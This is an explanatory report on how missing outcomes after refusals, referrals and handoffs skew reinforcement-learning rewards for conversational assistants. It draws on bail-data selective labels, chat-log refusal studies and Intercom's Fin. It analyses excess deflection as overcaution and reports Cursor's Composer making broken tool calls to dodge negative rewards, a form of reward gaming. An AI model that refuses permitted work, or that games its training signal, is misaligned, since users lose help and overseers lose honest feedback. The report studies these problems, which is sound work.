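# How Missing Outcomes Reward Refusals, Referrals and Handoffs in Conversational AI

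## Training on outcomes, and what happens when some are missing

Most current conversational assistants run on a large language model, a system that learned to write from a very large body of text. Companies use them for customer support, and people also ask them about health, law and money. After the initial training on text, developers usually train the model further on scored examples of its own replies. The scores can come from people who read the replies, or from the *outcome*, meaning what happened to the user's problem after the conversation, such as whether the company corrected the bill or the customer came back a week later with the same complaint. Training on outcomes is appealing because users want their problems solved. But when an assistant declines a request or sends the user to somebody else, the outcome is often missing from the training data.

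Suppose a phone company runs a support assistant, and a customer writes that the company charged her for three months on a line she had cancelled. She cancelled it in a shop, but her account has no record of it and she has lost the receipt. The assistant can try to settle the dispute by searching the records, working out when she cancelled and issuing a credit, or it can pass her to a human billing agent.

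If the assistant tries to issue the credit itself and gets the date wrong, the customer is credited for only one month of the three. When she writes again nine days later, the company's software links her second complaint to the first conversation, and the assistant now has a failure on its record. If the assistant transfers her to a billing agent instead, its log holds her message, a polite reply and the time of the transfer. That log looks the same whether the agent refunds her that afternoon or she waits forty minutes in a queue and gives up.

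| What happened | What the assistant's log holds |
| --- | --- |
| It tried, and the credit was right | The conversation, the credit, no further complaint |
| It tried, and the credit fell short | The conversation, the credit, a second complaint on day nine |
| It passed her on, and the agent refunded her | The conversation, the time of the transfer |
| It passed her on, and she gave up waiting | The conversation, the time of the transfer |

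Real services differ in what they log, but the example is enough to fix some terms. An *attempt* is a response that tries to do what the user asked, successfully or not. *Deflection* is the umbrella word for refusals, referrals and handoffs. In a *refusal* the assistant declines and offers no other route to help. In a *referral* it sends the user to an outside source, such as a doctor, a lawyer, a helpline or a web page. A *handoff*, which support staff also call escalation, passes the conversation to a person or another system within the same service, as with the billing agent above. (Support managers often use "deflection" for keeping customers away from human staff, which is nearly the opposite of a handoff. The word does not have that meaning here.)

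*Outcome censoring* occurs when the assistant's action keeps an outcome out of the training data. For example, the assistant refuses a request, the customer leaves, and nobody at the company learns what happened. *Outcome reassignment* occurs when an outcome is recorded under another party, so it does not count for or against the assistant. If the refund appears only in the billing agent's monthly figures, the company knows about it, but the assistant's training does not reflect it.

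Many deflections are right. A person with crushing chest pain needs an ambulance more than an explanation of heartburn, and an assistant that cannot authorise large refunds should find someone who can. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a working support assistant for a company's refer-a-friend programme, which can answer the customer, ask for clarification or hand the conversation to a human operator. Only the operators can see some of the customer records, so if a question depends on one of those records, the assistant should hand it over, however capable the model is. Training therefore needs to distinguish right deflections from wrong ones, not just make deflection rarer, and this requires some evidence of how users fared after each.

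### How a model learns from results

A language model writes a reply in small pieces. It uses the conversation so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece, and the software usually picks one partly at random. The model can therefore try to resolve a billing complaint one time and hand off the same complaint another time. Further training shifts these probabilities, and when the shifts are based on scores of the model's own behaviour, the method is called reinforcement learning.

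The service logs each conversation and any later information about its result. A rule written by the developer converts the result into a number called the *reward*, which might be 1 if the customer does not complain again and 0 if she does. The training software then adjusts the model's internal settings so that replies with high rewards become more likely in similar conversations and replies with low rewards become less likely. The updated model handles new conversations, which are logged for the next round of training.

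A score counts as high or low relative to a *baseline*, which is often the average score of the model's recent replies. If replies to billing disputes average 0.6, training reinforces a reply that scores 1, discourages one that scores 0, and leaves the model roughly unchanged after one that scores 0.6. The comparison matters because requests differ in difficulty. When nearly every reply to a request succeeds, success is weak evidence that a particular reply was good. Stoianov and colleagues use group relative policy optimization, in which the model writes several replies to the same conversation and the group's average score is the baseline for each of them.

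Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses programmers' responses to train the feature that suggests their next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) reports that an accepted suggestion earns a positive reward, a rejected one a negative reward, and showing nothing a reward of zero. The feature handled over 400 million requests a day, and the company needed only one and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. According to the post, most other providers instead trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label examples.

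Jain points out that there is sometimes too little information to know what the programmer will do next, and then the model should stay silent. So the developers gave showing nothing a reward of zero and chose the other rewards so that the model would make a suggestion only when acceptance was likely enough. Silence in a code editor also does the user little harm, since she goes on typing. A deflected billing dispute has an effective score in training too, but that score may come from a blank database field, without anyone having asked how the deflection affected the customer.

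Outcomes also take different amounts of time to arrive. A programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion within moments, but a billing dispute can last weeks. Training also requires scores for many trial replies that no customer will ever see. Developers therefore often train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the score of a response, and use its predictions to train the assistant. The reward model usually learns from people's evaluations of answers, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) outlines, but developers can also train it on outcomes. It must then score deflections too, including the kinds whose results nobody recorded.

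### Outcomes and ratings

The human evaluations in that usual arrangement are ratings. A *rating* is somebody's opinion of the reply, such as a user's thumbs-up or a paid reader's preference for one answer over another, while an outcome is a fact about the user's problem. The two can easily differ. A customer may thank the assistant for a warm, confident explanation of her bill that turns out to be wrong, or resent a handoff that gets her money back within the hour.

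Ratings and outcomes also treat deflection differently. A reader can rate a refusal as easily as an attempt, since both are text on the page, so training on ratings gives deflections an explicit score. That score may be harsh if it comes from an irritated user, or generous if it comes from a paid reader told to favour caution, and it may be a poor guide to what happened to the person who asked. Outcomes provide much better evidence about attempts, but a deflection may have no recorded outcome at all. A developer who moves from ratings to outcomes can therefore lose information about deflections while learning more about attempts.

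Some signals fall between the two. *RAW* (2026) uses public chat logs to measure how users react to refusals, including whether they re-engage afterwards. Many people would trust this behaviour over a stated opinion. But the logs end with the chat, so they don't show whether a user who left after a refusal found help elsewhere within minutes or dropped the matter.

A measure that sounds like an outcome may not be one. Stoianov and colleagues report the share of conversations that close without a human operator, and they track repeat contact separately because a closed conversation is not necessarily a resolved one. If a developer used the closure figure alone as the reward, every handoff would count against the assistant, including the necessary ones, while a referral to a web page would count in its favour as long as the customer then left. Whether training on results encourages or discourages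 a given kind of deflection therefore depends on what the developer records and what number is used in place of the outcomes that aren't recorded.

### Selective labels

Researchers had already met a similar problem in the courts, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Suppose someone wants to use past cases to build a model that predicts who would commit another offence if released. The files show whether released defendants reoffended, but they have no such outcome for defendants kept in jail, who never had the chance to reoffend.

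*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this situation. In machine learning, a label is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict. Labels are *selective* when the result is seen only for the cases the decision-maker chose to act on. The paper's bail example concerns defendants who fail to return to court. The same problem arises whenever one of the available decisions prevents the result from being seen. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) adds the examples of rejected loan applicants and job candidates who were not hired.

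More of the same data does not fix this. The released defendants are not a random sample, since judges released them because they looked safe, perhaps partly because of something that was never recorded in the file, such as how a defendant answered questions. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains the consequence. The court wants to know how likely a defendant is to reoffend, but a model trained on the files estimates how likely reoffending is among similar people whom a judge chose to release. Judges hardly ever release some kinds of defendants. In New Hampshire, for instance, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. For such cases the model can only extrapolate from other kinds of defendants, and the extrapolation may be wrong without any sign of the error in the data.

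Missing outcomes also make excess caution harder to detect than failed attempts. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a small-loans company on whether software could improve on its loan officers. When the software would have rejected a loan that an officer had approved, the company could check whether the borrower repaid, but it had no repayment record for loans that only the software would have approved. Similarly, a support log can show which attempts went badly, but it can't show when the assistant was too cautious and deflected a dispute it would have solved.

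### When the assistant does the selecting

In the simplest version of the bail problem, judges make the decisions and a model is later trained on the records, so the model's mistakes don't affect its training data. An assistant that learns from its own conversations fills both roles. Each version attempts some requests and deflects others, and those choices determine which results are available to train the next version.

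*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) examines this difficulty for bail and lending. Once a decision rule is in use, it determines which data come in afterwards. If an early rule turns away every applicant from some group, no repayment records for that group arrive, and whoever trains the next rule cannot find out that the first was mistaken. Much the same could happen with the phone company's assistant. Suppose it does badly on disputes about shop cancellations in its first month and soon hands over all of them. If the company then gave it access to the shops' records, it could settle most of these disputes, but its logs would not show the improvement until it started attempting them again.

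Training also needs a reward value for cases where the outcome is missing. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives a positive reward for accepting someone who succeeds, a negative one for accepting someone who fails, and zero for a rejection. He acknowledges that the true value of a rejection can't be known, because no outcome follows it, but suspects that the rejected person is worse off. Zero is reasonable for a bank's own accounts, since a loan it never made neither earned nor lost money. It is harder to defend for an assistant whose job is to help the person asking, because it treats the customer waiting in the queue as though nothing had happened to her.

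The assistant's developers have one advantage over the court in the bail comparison, because they can sometimes find out what happened after the assistant passed a customer on. A defendant in jail cannot reoffend outside it, so there is no outcome to find. The customer still has her billing problem, and it still ends somehow. Developers can only estimate what would have happened if the assistant had tried to solve it, but the actual outcome may well be recorded in a billing agent's file or on her bank statement. Whether anyone can match that record to the original conversation depends a good deal on where the assistant sent her.

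## Where the outcome goes after a refusal, a referral or a handoff

The phone company's assistant could deflect the customer with the cancelled line by telling her only that it can't discuss disputed charges, sending her back to the shop where she cancelled, or transferring her to a billing agent. In each case, different people find out how the dispute ends.

### Refusals

After a refusal, nobody takes over the case. The customer may rephrase her request, give up, or try a search engine or a rival chatbot. If she writes again in the same conversation, the company's log records that message. Otherwise the conversation ends without another message from her, as many successful conversations do.

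Ordinary logs don't reliably show how often refusals drive people away, because the requests that models refuse differ from the ones they answer. In one set of conversations with Koala-13b, an early open chatbot, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. But people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the reply, and adjusting for this reduced the gap to about 3 points.

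Pavel Kireyev of the London School of Economics, who reports that comparison in *RAW*, avoids the problem by using the randomness in how models write. One version of GPT-4 Turbo received the exact same request for a cartoon episode ten times and refused it nine times. Chance mostly determined which conversation got the answer, so if users behave differently after a refusal than after an answer, the refusal is the likely reason. Kireyev looks for near-identical prompts like these and adjusts statistically for the remaining differences in content and risk.

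His data come from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds conversations from a demonstration site where people tried out various models in 2023, and WildChat holds conversations from a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. He divides about 354,000 conversations with 15 models into 19 cells, each covering one model in one pool of conversations. A language model labels the first reply in each conversation as a refusal or not, and he measures whether the user then sends another message. He analyzes only prompts that OpenAI's moderation software scores as at least slightly risky, because refusals cluster there.

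Thirteen cells have enough data for a reasonably precise estimate. The last column below gives a range of plausible values for each. Where the range includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

| Model | Conversations | Change in users who continue after a refusal (percentage points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky sample | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
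| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky sample | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky sample | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky sample | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, risky sample | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
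| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, risky sample | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b (no chat training) | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky sample | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

Seven cells show a clear drop, between 2.9 and 17.4 points, and six show no clear effect. Of those six, GPT-3.5 Turbo has a range so wide that it rules out very little. The range for GPT-4.1 mini is narrow, but only about 2 in 100 users in that cell continued even after an answer, as estimated from the paper's analysis of labelling errors, so a refusal could not lower the rate much. By the same method, about 34 in 100 of the users whom the March 2023 GPT-4 refused would have written again if it had answered, but only about 17 did. Across the seven clear cells, refusals removed between a quarter and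 a half of the further messages that users would otherwise have sent.

The loss also depends on who is asking. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points on general WildChat traffic and 2.9 on the riskier sample, which is a good reason not to read the table as a ranking of models.

Users who stay in the conversation after a refusal often haven't accepted it. Kireyev had a language model sort the messages that followed refusals, and 58% of the non-empty ones repeated or rephrased the request. Another 20% tried to get around the refusal, for example by asking the model to play a character without rules, and about 8% were complaints. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo cell, 41% of the follow-up messages were empty. An empty message makes the model respond again, and in a spot check it often then produced what it had just refused. A persistent user's log can therefore contain a refusal followed by a success.

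The retry may also happen in a new conversation. One WildChat user sent GPT-4 Turbo the same question twice in a month. The model refused it in one conversation, which the user abandoned, and answered it in the other, which the user continued. Software that reads one conversation at a time would count the refused request as abandoned, even though the same person got an answer elsewhere on the site. Such repeats are common in the three largest WildChat cells, where most of the matched pairs came from a single internet address. In the two of those cells that involve GPT-4 Turbo, the drops were at least as large when Kireyev compared only different users, so repeats don't explain them away.

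*RAW* measures only whether people keep typing, so the link to missing outcomes is an inference. Often a developer's only evidence about a reply is the user's next message, which might say thanks, that the code still crashes, or that the form was the wrong one. If refusals make that message less likely, they remove some of the evidence. But about two thirds of those GPT-4 users would have sent nothing more even after an answer, so refusals add to a silence that is already common. A user who goes silent after an answer may also have got what she needed from the reply, unlike one who goes silent after a refusal.

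I would not apply the percentages to a support service. Kireyev doesn't either, and warns that both sites attract enthusiasts and testers. A customer with three months of wrong charges would presumably push harder than somebody trying out a free chatbot. All the prompts are in English, and the newest model dates from April 2025. The refusal label is also imperfect. Two labelling models agreed on 89% of replies, and some of the replies that one of them labelled refusals are partial answers, such as declining one thing and offering another. With the second model's labels alone, the drops for the three older GPT-4 versions remain clear, but the drop for Vicuna-13b does not.

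Models that refuse often are especially hard to study this way. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts it received, which left too few comparable answers for a precise estimate. A drop within one conversation may also understate the loss, because some people stop using the service and the log never includes their later problems. *RAW* cites 2020 research on a banking chatbot, which found that a single failure to make progress preceded about 45% of long-term abandonments.

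### Referrals

A referral leaves the outcome with someone outside the service. Suppose a chatbot tells a person to see a doctor about a mole that has changed shape. If she goes, the diagnosis enters the practice's records. The doctor doesn't know which conversation prompted the visit, has nobody to report back to, and must keep the patient's information confidential anyway. A lawyer is in much the same position, and a helpline may never ask for the caller's name. This is technically outcome reassignment, but for the chatbot's developer it is hardly different from having no record.

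The assistant might tell the phone company's customer to go back to the shop with some identification. The shop may find her cancellation form and refund her, or the staff may tell her that only the support team can issue credits. She may also never go, because the shop is forty minutes away and the disputed amount is small. In all three cases, the assistant's log ends with the advice and doesn't record the outcome.

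Some results come back, but they are not a representative sample. If the shop turns her away, she will probably write to support again, and the software will link that complaint to the first conversation. If the shop refunds her, she has no reason to write. A company that waits for customers to return will therefore hear more about failed referrals than successful ones, and its records may make referring look worse than it is. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot gets less of this corrective feedback. A user who returns with her doctor's verdict will often start a new conversation, perhaps weeks later, and to link the two the developer would have to recognise that both concern the same mole.

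The size of the loss depends partly on how many people follow the advice, and neither *RAW* nor the Intercom documents discussed below measure that. A developer can log whether the user clicks a link, but a click only shows that she opened the page. To learn more, somebody has to ask her later or, with her permission, match her conversation to the other organisation's records. People who went to the doctor may be more willing to answer a follow-up question than people who meant to go and didn't.

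### Handoffs

After a handoff, the case stays inside the service, so the result is usually somewhere in the company's own systems. Intercom, which sells customer-support software, gives an unusually detailed view of how such systems record results. Its AI agent, Fin, answers other businesses' customers by chat, email and phone. Intercom charges those businesses by result, so it has to define what counts as one.

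Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, sets out the categories on Intercom's help site. For ordinary support conversations the main ones are these:

| What happened | How Intercom classes it | Charge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fin answered, and the customer confirmed that the answer was satisfactory | Resolution (confirmed) | $0.99 |
| Fin answered, and the customer left without asking for more help | Resolution (assumed) | $0.99 |
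| Fin followed a procedure that the business had set up to end with a person or another workflow | Procedure handoff | $0.99 |
| The customer asked for a person, Fin couldn't resolve the question, or a general escalation rule applied | Escalated | None |
| Fin asked a clarifying question, the customer never replied, and the conversation closed | Abandoned, with no resolution state | None |

Intercom has charged for procedure handoffs only since 12 March 2026, when it widened the basic unit of Fin's pricing from resolutions to "outcomes", which include handoffs that the business has planned in advance. In Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026), its technology chief Darragh Curran argues that Fin often does much of the work before such a handoff. The old pricing did not count this work. In a billing dispute, for example, Fin may collect the details and take some of the steps, then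 pass the case to a person because the business wants one to confirm the result.

The phone company could write a procedure for disputed charges in which Fin checks the account, asks when the customer cancelled and passes her to the billing team. When Fin completes those steps, Intercom classes the conversation as a procedure handoff and charges the company 99 cents. If the company has no such procedure and the customer asks for a person, Intercom classes the conversation as escalated and charges nothing. The same billing agent may take the case either way. Neither category depends on whether he later refunds her, because both describe why Fin stopped.

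(A procedure handoff is thus an "outcome" in Intercom's sense as soon as Fin passes the customer on, whatever then happens to her problem.)

The categories for sales conversations work similarly. If Fin finds that a potential buyer meets the business's criteria and sends her to book a call, start a trial or sign up on her own, Sher lists this as a "qualification" that costs $9.99. The charge depends on the match and the routing, not on whether she becomes a customer. Turning away a potential buyer who doesn't meet the criteria costs 99 cents, so a deflection can have an explicit price even when nobody checks what happened to the person afterward.

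#### What the log holds when a person takes over

Some businesses connect Fin to their own software through a programming interface, and Intercom's *Escalate to a human* describes what happens when Fin escalates one of these conversations. The conversation closes with its resolution state set to "escalated". If the business also uses Intercom's help desk, Fin by default opens a new conversation for the human agent and attaches its summary as an internal note, but the business can change this.

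Information therefore passes forward from Fin to the human agent. If the billing agent issues the refund, he does so in the new conversation, and the old one closes with "escalated" as its final state. To find out what happened to the people Fin passed on, someone has to link the two conversations. That should be fairly easy when both are in Intercom's help desk, but it is harder for a business that runs Fin on another platform, where Intercom opens no second conversation and the business makes the transfer itself.

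Fin can also get credit for a person's work. Sher explains that a conversation still counts as a resolution if Fin has answered a customer, she hasn't asked for more help, and a member of staff then joins of his own accord. It also counts if the staff member closes the conversation while it is still with Fin. It does not count if Fin had told the customer that it had no answer and a colleague then stepped in.

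A business can have Fin collect some information before it passes a customer to a person. If a customer asks for a person but stops replying when Fin asks for those details, Intercom marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. This seems to be an exception to the general rule on the same page, that Intercom doesn't charge when a customer asks for a person. The customer may have solved the problem herself or lost patience with the questions, but Intercom records the unfinished handoff as a success in both cases.

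#### Silence after an answer

Most satisfied customers don't say they are satisfied, so a company that counted only explicit thanks would miss many real successes. Assumed resolutions include these successes, but they also include conversations with customers who left unhappy. Sher says that if a frustrated customer just leaves after Fin's answer, Intercom counts the conversation as an assumed resolution and charges for it. If Fin detects the frustration and escalates, Intercom doesn't charge. On the phone, Intercom counts an outcome when the caller has received at least one answer and the call then ends.

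Intercom corrects some of these errors. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the recorded resolution, even in a later billing period. The published rule doesn't mention customers who open a new conversation, call instead or dispute the charge with their bank, so those failures may well stay in the log as successes.

A referral could also count as an assumed resolution. Suppose Fin tells a customer to contact her bank, and she leaves. Intercom's rule requires an actual answer, which excludes a greeting but might well include directions to the bank. If it does, Intercom would treat her silence as a resolution, whether or not the bank helped her. If Fin had said plainly that it had no answer, the conversation would more likely be classed as abandoned if she gave up, or escalated if she asked for a person. The classification of a deflection can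 therefore depend on small differences in wording and on whether the customer objects.

These categories affect how people read the headline figures. Fin's average resolution rate across its customers was 67% in March 2026. *The age of vertical models is here*, Intercom's announcement of a new model for Fin, describes a games business whose rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight, and calls this a 22% reduction in unresolved conversations. "Unresolved" here means that Fin didn't resolve them, so it includes the conversation of a player who reached a member of staff and recovered his account within ten minutes. If a player gave up after a useless answer, that conversation may count as resolved. The whole-group success rate, the share of all users whose problem got solved by anyone, could have risen by more or less than the resolution rate.

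### What Fin's models learn from

Doyle explains in *AI model training and fine-tuning* that Intercom trains its own models for Fin on logs of Fin's conversations, after removing details that could identify people or businesses. Intercom does not use conversations between its customers' human agents and their end-users. Doyle says the training data typically include what Fin and the user wrote, the help articles Fin retrieved, and attributes such as the date and the length of the answer.

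If the phone company used Fin, the training data would thus exclude the part of the dispute in which the billing agent finds the cancellation and issues the credit. The rule is understandable, since businesses may not want their staff's conversations used to train a supplier's model, but it means the model can't learn from how a person solved the problem that Fin passed on. It's less clear whether the model gets any indirect sign of the result. The rule might allow a simple marker that the case ended well, since that isn't a conversation, but Doyle's examples don't include one. He also doesn't say what happens to the later part of a thread that Fin starts and a person finishes.

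A company that wants to match an escalated conversation with a later refund or complaint has to do it before removing names and account numbers, because afterwards there is little left to match on.

Intercom automatically excludes businesses from the training data if they store their data in its European or Australian regions, have trial accounts or are on some older negotiated contracts. It also excludes businesses that have signed a business associate agreement, the contract that American health organisations use with suppliers who handle patient information. The data therefore lacks even Fin's side of many health conversations, where the result of a referral matters a great deal.

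Intercom's announcement of Apex 1.0, the model behind the games business's improvement, seems to conflict with the help page. In it, Intercom credits tests built from billions of data points on "human and agent" customer service interactions. If "human" means support staff, their conversations contributed to those tests. Both statements can be true if Intercom uses those conversations to build its tests and keeps them out of the training text, but Intercom doesn't make that distinction in the announcement.

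#### Is Fin trained on resolutions?

Intercom has said repeatedly that it wants Fin to learn from its results, and when it announced that it would train its own models, it described the aim as a version of Fin that "learns from every successful resolution". Intercom's *Was that helpful?* calls the resolution rate Fin's main measure of performance and says that detecting resolutions accurately directly affects the company's revenue. Neither statement specifies a training method. Developers can use successes without rewards, for instance by training a model to imitate good conversations.

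The most specific public claim comes from VentureBeat, which reported that Intercom had built reinforcement learning systems for Apex 1.0 "grounded in real resolution outcomes". That wording is the reporter's. Intercom's announcement of the model describes training with its tests and doesn't mention reinforcement learning. The company's glossary entry, *Reinforcement Learning*, says that Fin uses the method alongside human oversight, but it is a general introduction and gives no details of the training.

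Some version of Fin, then, has probably received rewards tied to resolutions. None of these descriptions gives the reward for an escalated conversation, an abandoned one or a procedure handoff. Developers could count an escalation as a failure, leave it out or give it its own value, and a model can learn quite different habits depending on which they choose.

#### How Fin decides to escalate

*To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (Yarullin, 2025) describes how Intercom built a separate model to decide when Fin should hand a conversation to a person. For each conversation, the model chooses whether to escalate at once, offer the customer a person, or let Fin continue. Its input is the conversation so far and the business's own escalation guidelines, such as an instruction to hand over anyone who asks about a specific order. By September 2025, 75% of Fin's traffic came with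 such guidelines.

Intercom first used a large language model to make the decision. It then trained smaller models on 100,000 examples that the large model had labelled, and they reached 97% accuracy. It trained the final version on 4 million examples to predict the decision, the reason for it and the guideline that applied. This version handles about 90% of cases, with accuracy above 98%. A large language model handles the rest, which are mostly very long or complicated.

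Accuracy here presumably means agreement with the labels. A label can record that a customer asked for a person, or that a guideline covered her question, and a model can predict either one correctly without anyone knowing what happened to her afterwards. The training Yarullin describes teaches the router to predict such labels and doesn't reward it for resolved conversations. So even if missing outcomes distort the rewards of Fin's answering model, the router he describes would not learn that distortion directly.

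Intercom tested the router against the previous system in an experiment, and both the resolution rate and the number of confirmed resolutions rose by a statistically significant amount. The confirmed resolutions matter because a router that only kept frustrated people away from staff could raise the number of assumed resolutions without helping anyone, but it would struggle to make more customers say they were satisfied. However, the experiment counts customers who reached a person as unresolved under both systems, however well or badly that person treated them.

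Fin's answering model can deflect questions, as its router can. Intercom's *Fin's CX Model Suite* says the newer answering model, Apex 2.0, either gives a direct answer or decides that the question needs a human. Intercom advertises this restraint as a strength and reports 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than with Apex 1.0. If rewards based on resolutions do affect when Fin hands over, they are more likely to do so through the answering model than through the router.

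#### What the prices can and can't tell

The price list determines what a business pays Intercom, but a developer can use different rewards in training. Since March 2026, a procedure handoff has earned Intercom the same 99 cents as a resolution, but it doesn't raise Fin's resolution rate, which covers only conversations that Fin resolves without a person.

If the prices did influence Fin's behaviour, most of them would discourage escalation. Intercom earns nothing when Fin escalates an unplanned case and 99 cents when the customer leaves quietly after an answer, so it has a commercial incentive for Fin to answer too often. Planned handoffs are an exception, but the business using Fin decides where they belong. Intercom's documents don't show that Fin escalates too much, but they do show that a well-run commercial service can record in detail why its assistant stopped and still keep the eventual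 result of many conversations elsewhere.

The table sets out where the result goes after each kind of deflection, and how it might still reach the assistant's developer.

| Route | What the assistant's log usually lacks | Who receives the result | How it might come back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | Whether the user solved the problem another way or gave up | Often only the user, or a rival service | She tries again in the same chat, or the developer links her later conversations |
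| Referral | Whether she followed the advice, and whether it helped | The doctor, lawyer, helpline or other outside source | A follow-up question, a match with outside records, or a complaint if the referral failed |
| Handoff | What the person or other system did after taking over | The human agent or team, often under a separate conversation | The company joins the two records before it removes identifying details |

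## How a missing outcome becomes a reward for deflecting

If the billing agent's refund never reaches the assistant's training data, the training software must skip the conversation that ended in the transfer, score it as a failure or fill in some other number. Each of these works like a reward for deflecting, and some short algebra gives the size of that reward.

Count an outcome as 1 if the user ends up with her problem solved and 0 if she doesn't. Four quantities then describe a request *x*:

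- *q(x)* is the expected result of attempting it. If the assistant would settle 60% of disputes like this one, *q* is 0.6.
- *v(x)* is the value of deflecting it, meaning how well the user's problem really turns out afterwards, less the cost and delay of the other help.
- *c* is the deflection score, the reward that training in effect gives to a deflection, whether or not anyone set it on purpose.
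- *p* is the model's current chance of attempting the request.

The assistant should attempt a request when *q* exceeds *v*, but because *v* is missing from the data, training teaches it to attempt when *q* exceeds *c*. If *c* is higher than *v*, the assistant learns to deflect requests whose *q* lies between the two, even though an attempt would have served those users better. If *c* is lower than *v*, it learns to attempt requests that somebody else would have handled better.

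Some developers choose *c* deliberately. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, keeps the reward for a rejection at zero and sets the reward for an acceptance at 1 − *c* if the person succeeds and −*c* if she fails. Those are the scores 1, 0 and *c* with *c* subtracted from each, so accepting pays on average when her chance of success is above *c*. Jain's numbers for Cursor's code editor work the same way: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one, against zero for silence, which makes *c* 0.25. (The reward Cursor really uses is more complicated, and also depends on the size of the suggestion.)

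With missing outcomes, nobody has to choose *c*. The training method supplies a value anyway.

### What one training step does

This report derives the algebra below, except where it cites a source. The derivation starts from the policy gradient, the standard update that *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) sets out for language models.

The odds of an attempt are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Training that lowers the log-odds makes attempts less common and deflections more common.

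After each reply, the software subtracts the baseline *b* from the reward and multiplies the difference by a factor that measures how the probability of that reply changes with the log-odds. The factor is 1 − *p* for an attempt and −*p* for a deflection.

| Reply | How often it occurs | Average change in the log-odds of attempting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempt | *p* | (1 − *p*)(*q* − *b*) |
| Deflection with score *c* | 1 − *p* | −*p*(*c* − *b*) |

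Multiplying each change by its frequency and adding the two gives the expected update, apart from a constant for the step size:

*p*(1 − *p*)(*q* − *b*) − *p*(1 − *p*)(*c* − *b*) = **_p_(1 − _p_)(_q_ − _c_)**

The baseline can make training less noisy, but it cancels out of the average update, whose direction depends only on whether *q* is above or below *c*.

Now suppose the software drops every deflection because deflections have no outcome. Only the attempts contribute, so the expected update is **_p_(1 − _p_)(_q_ − _b_)**. This is the same formula with *b* in place of *c*, so dropping a deflection has the same average effect as scoring it at the baseline.

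Training can reinforce a reply that never appears in its data, because the probabilities of attempting and deflecting add up to one. Whatever makes attempts less likely makes deflections more likely. For example, a run of below-average attempts at shop-cancellation disputes is enough to make the model transfer more customers, even if the data includes no transfers.

Han and Hu prove a closely related result. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the expected update as long as training keeps every reply at its proper weight, but it generally does once training masks out some replies. They study masking used to handle a mismatch between the software that writes the replies and the software that trains the model, but the arithmetic is the same when replies are masked because a database field is empty.

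*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a real case from Cursor, which trained its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. The developers at first discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid call to a tool such as the file reader. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never brought a negative reward. The developers fixed this by keeping the broken calls and scoring them as bad results. The post can't confirm the formula, because a broken call isn't a refusal or a referral and the post doesn't give the baseline, but it does show a model moving towards the behaviour that the filter removes.

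The push towards attempting or deflecting also scales with *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when the model attempts half the time and shrinks towards zero as the model settles on one behaviour, because training can only reinforce what the model sometimes does. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave a small model the option of answering "I don't know" to maths problems. It used the option in 0.03% of cases before training, and reinforcement learning alone never increased that rate, which they put down to too little exploration. Similarly, if an assistant deflects nearly everything, the push towards attempting stays tiny even if *q* rises well above *c*.

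### The choice of baseline

When deflections drop out of the data, the baseline decides what the model learns about them.

With *b* = 0, the update is *p*(1 − *p*)*q*, which is never negative. Training therefore pushes the model towards attempting every kind of request where attempts sometimes succeed, however poor the odds. The same can happen without a baseline, when a developer trains the model to imitate logged conversations in proportion to their rewards. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses this method on simulated conversations to teach a model when to ask clarifying questions. In the basic version, all rewards are zero or above and a conversation with reward zero contributes nothing, so dropping a deflection has the same effect as scoring it as a failure.

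A more common baseline is the average of all recorded outcomes. If attempts succeed 75% of the time overall, *b* is 0.75, and so is the deflection score. The model then learns to deflect any request on which it does worse than its own average. That includes a dispute it would settle 60% of the time, even if the customer has nowhere else to go.

A per-request baseline compares an attempt only with other attempts at the same request. Then *b* equals *q(x)*, and the push becomes *p*(1 − *p*)(*q* − *q*), which is zero. Training still teaches the model which ways of attempting work best, but on average it doesn't push the model toward either attempting or deflecting.

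### A hundred requests

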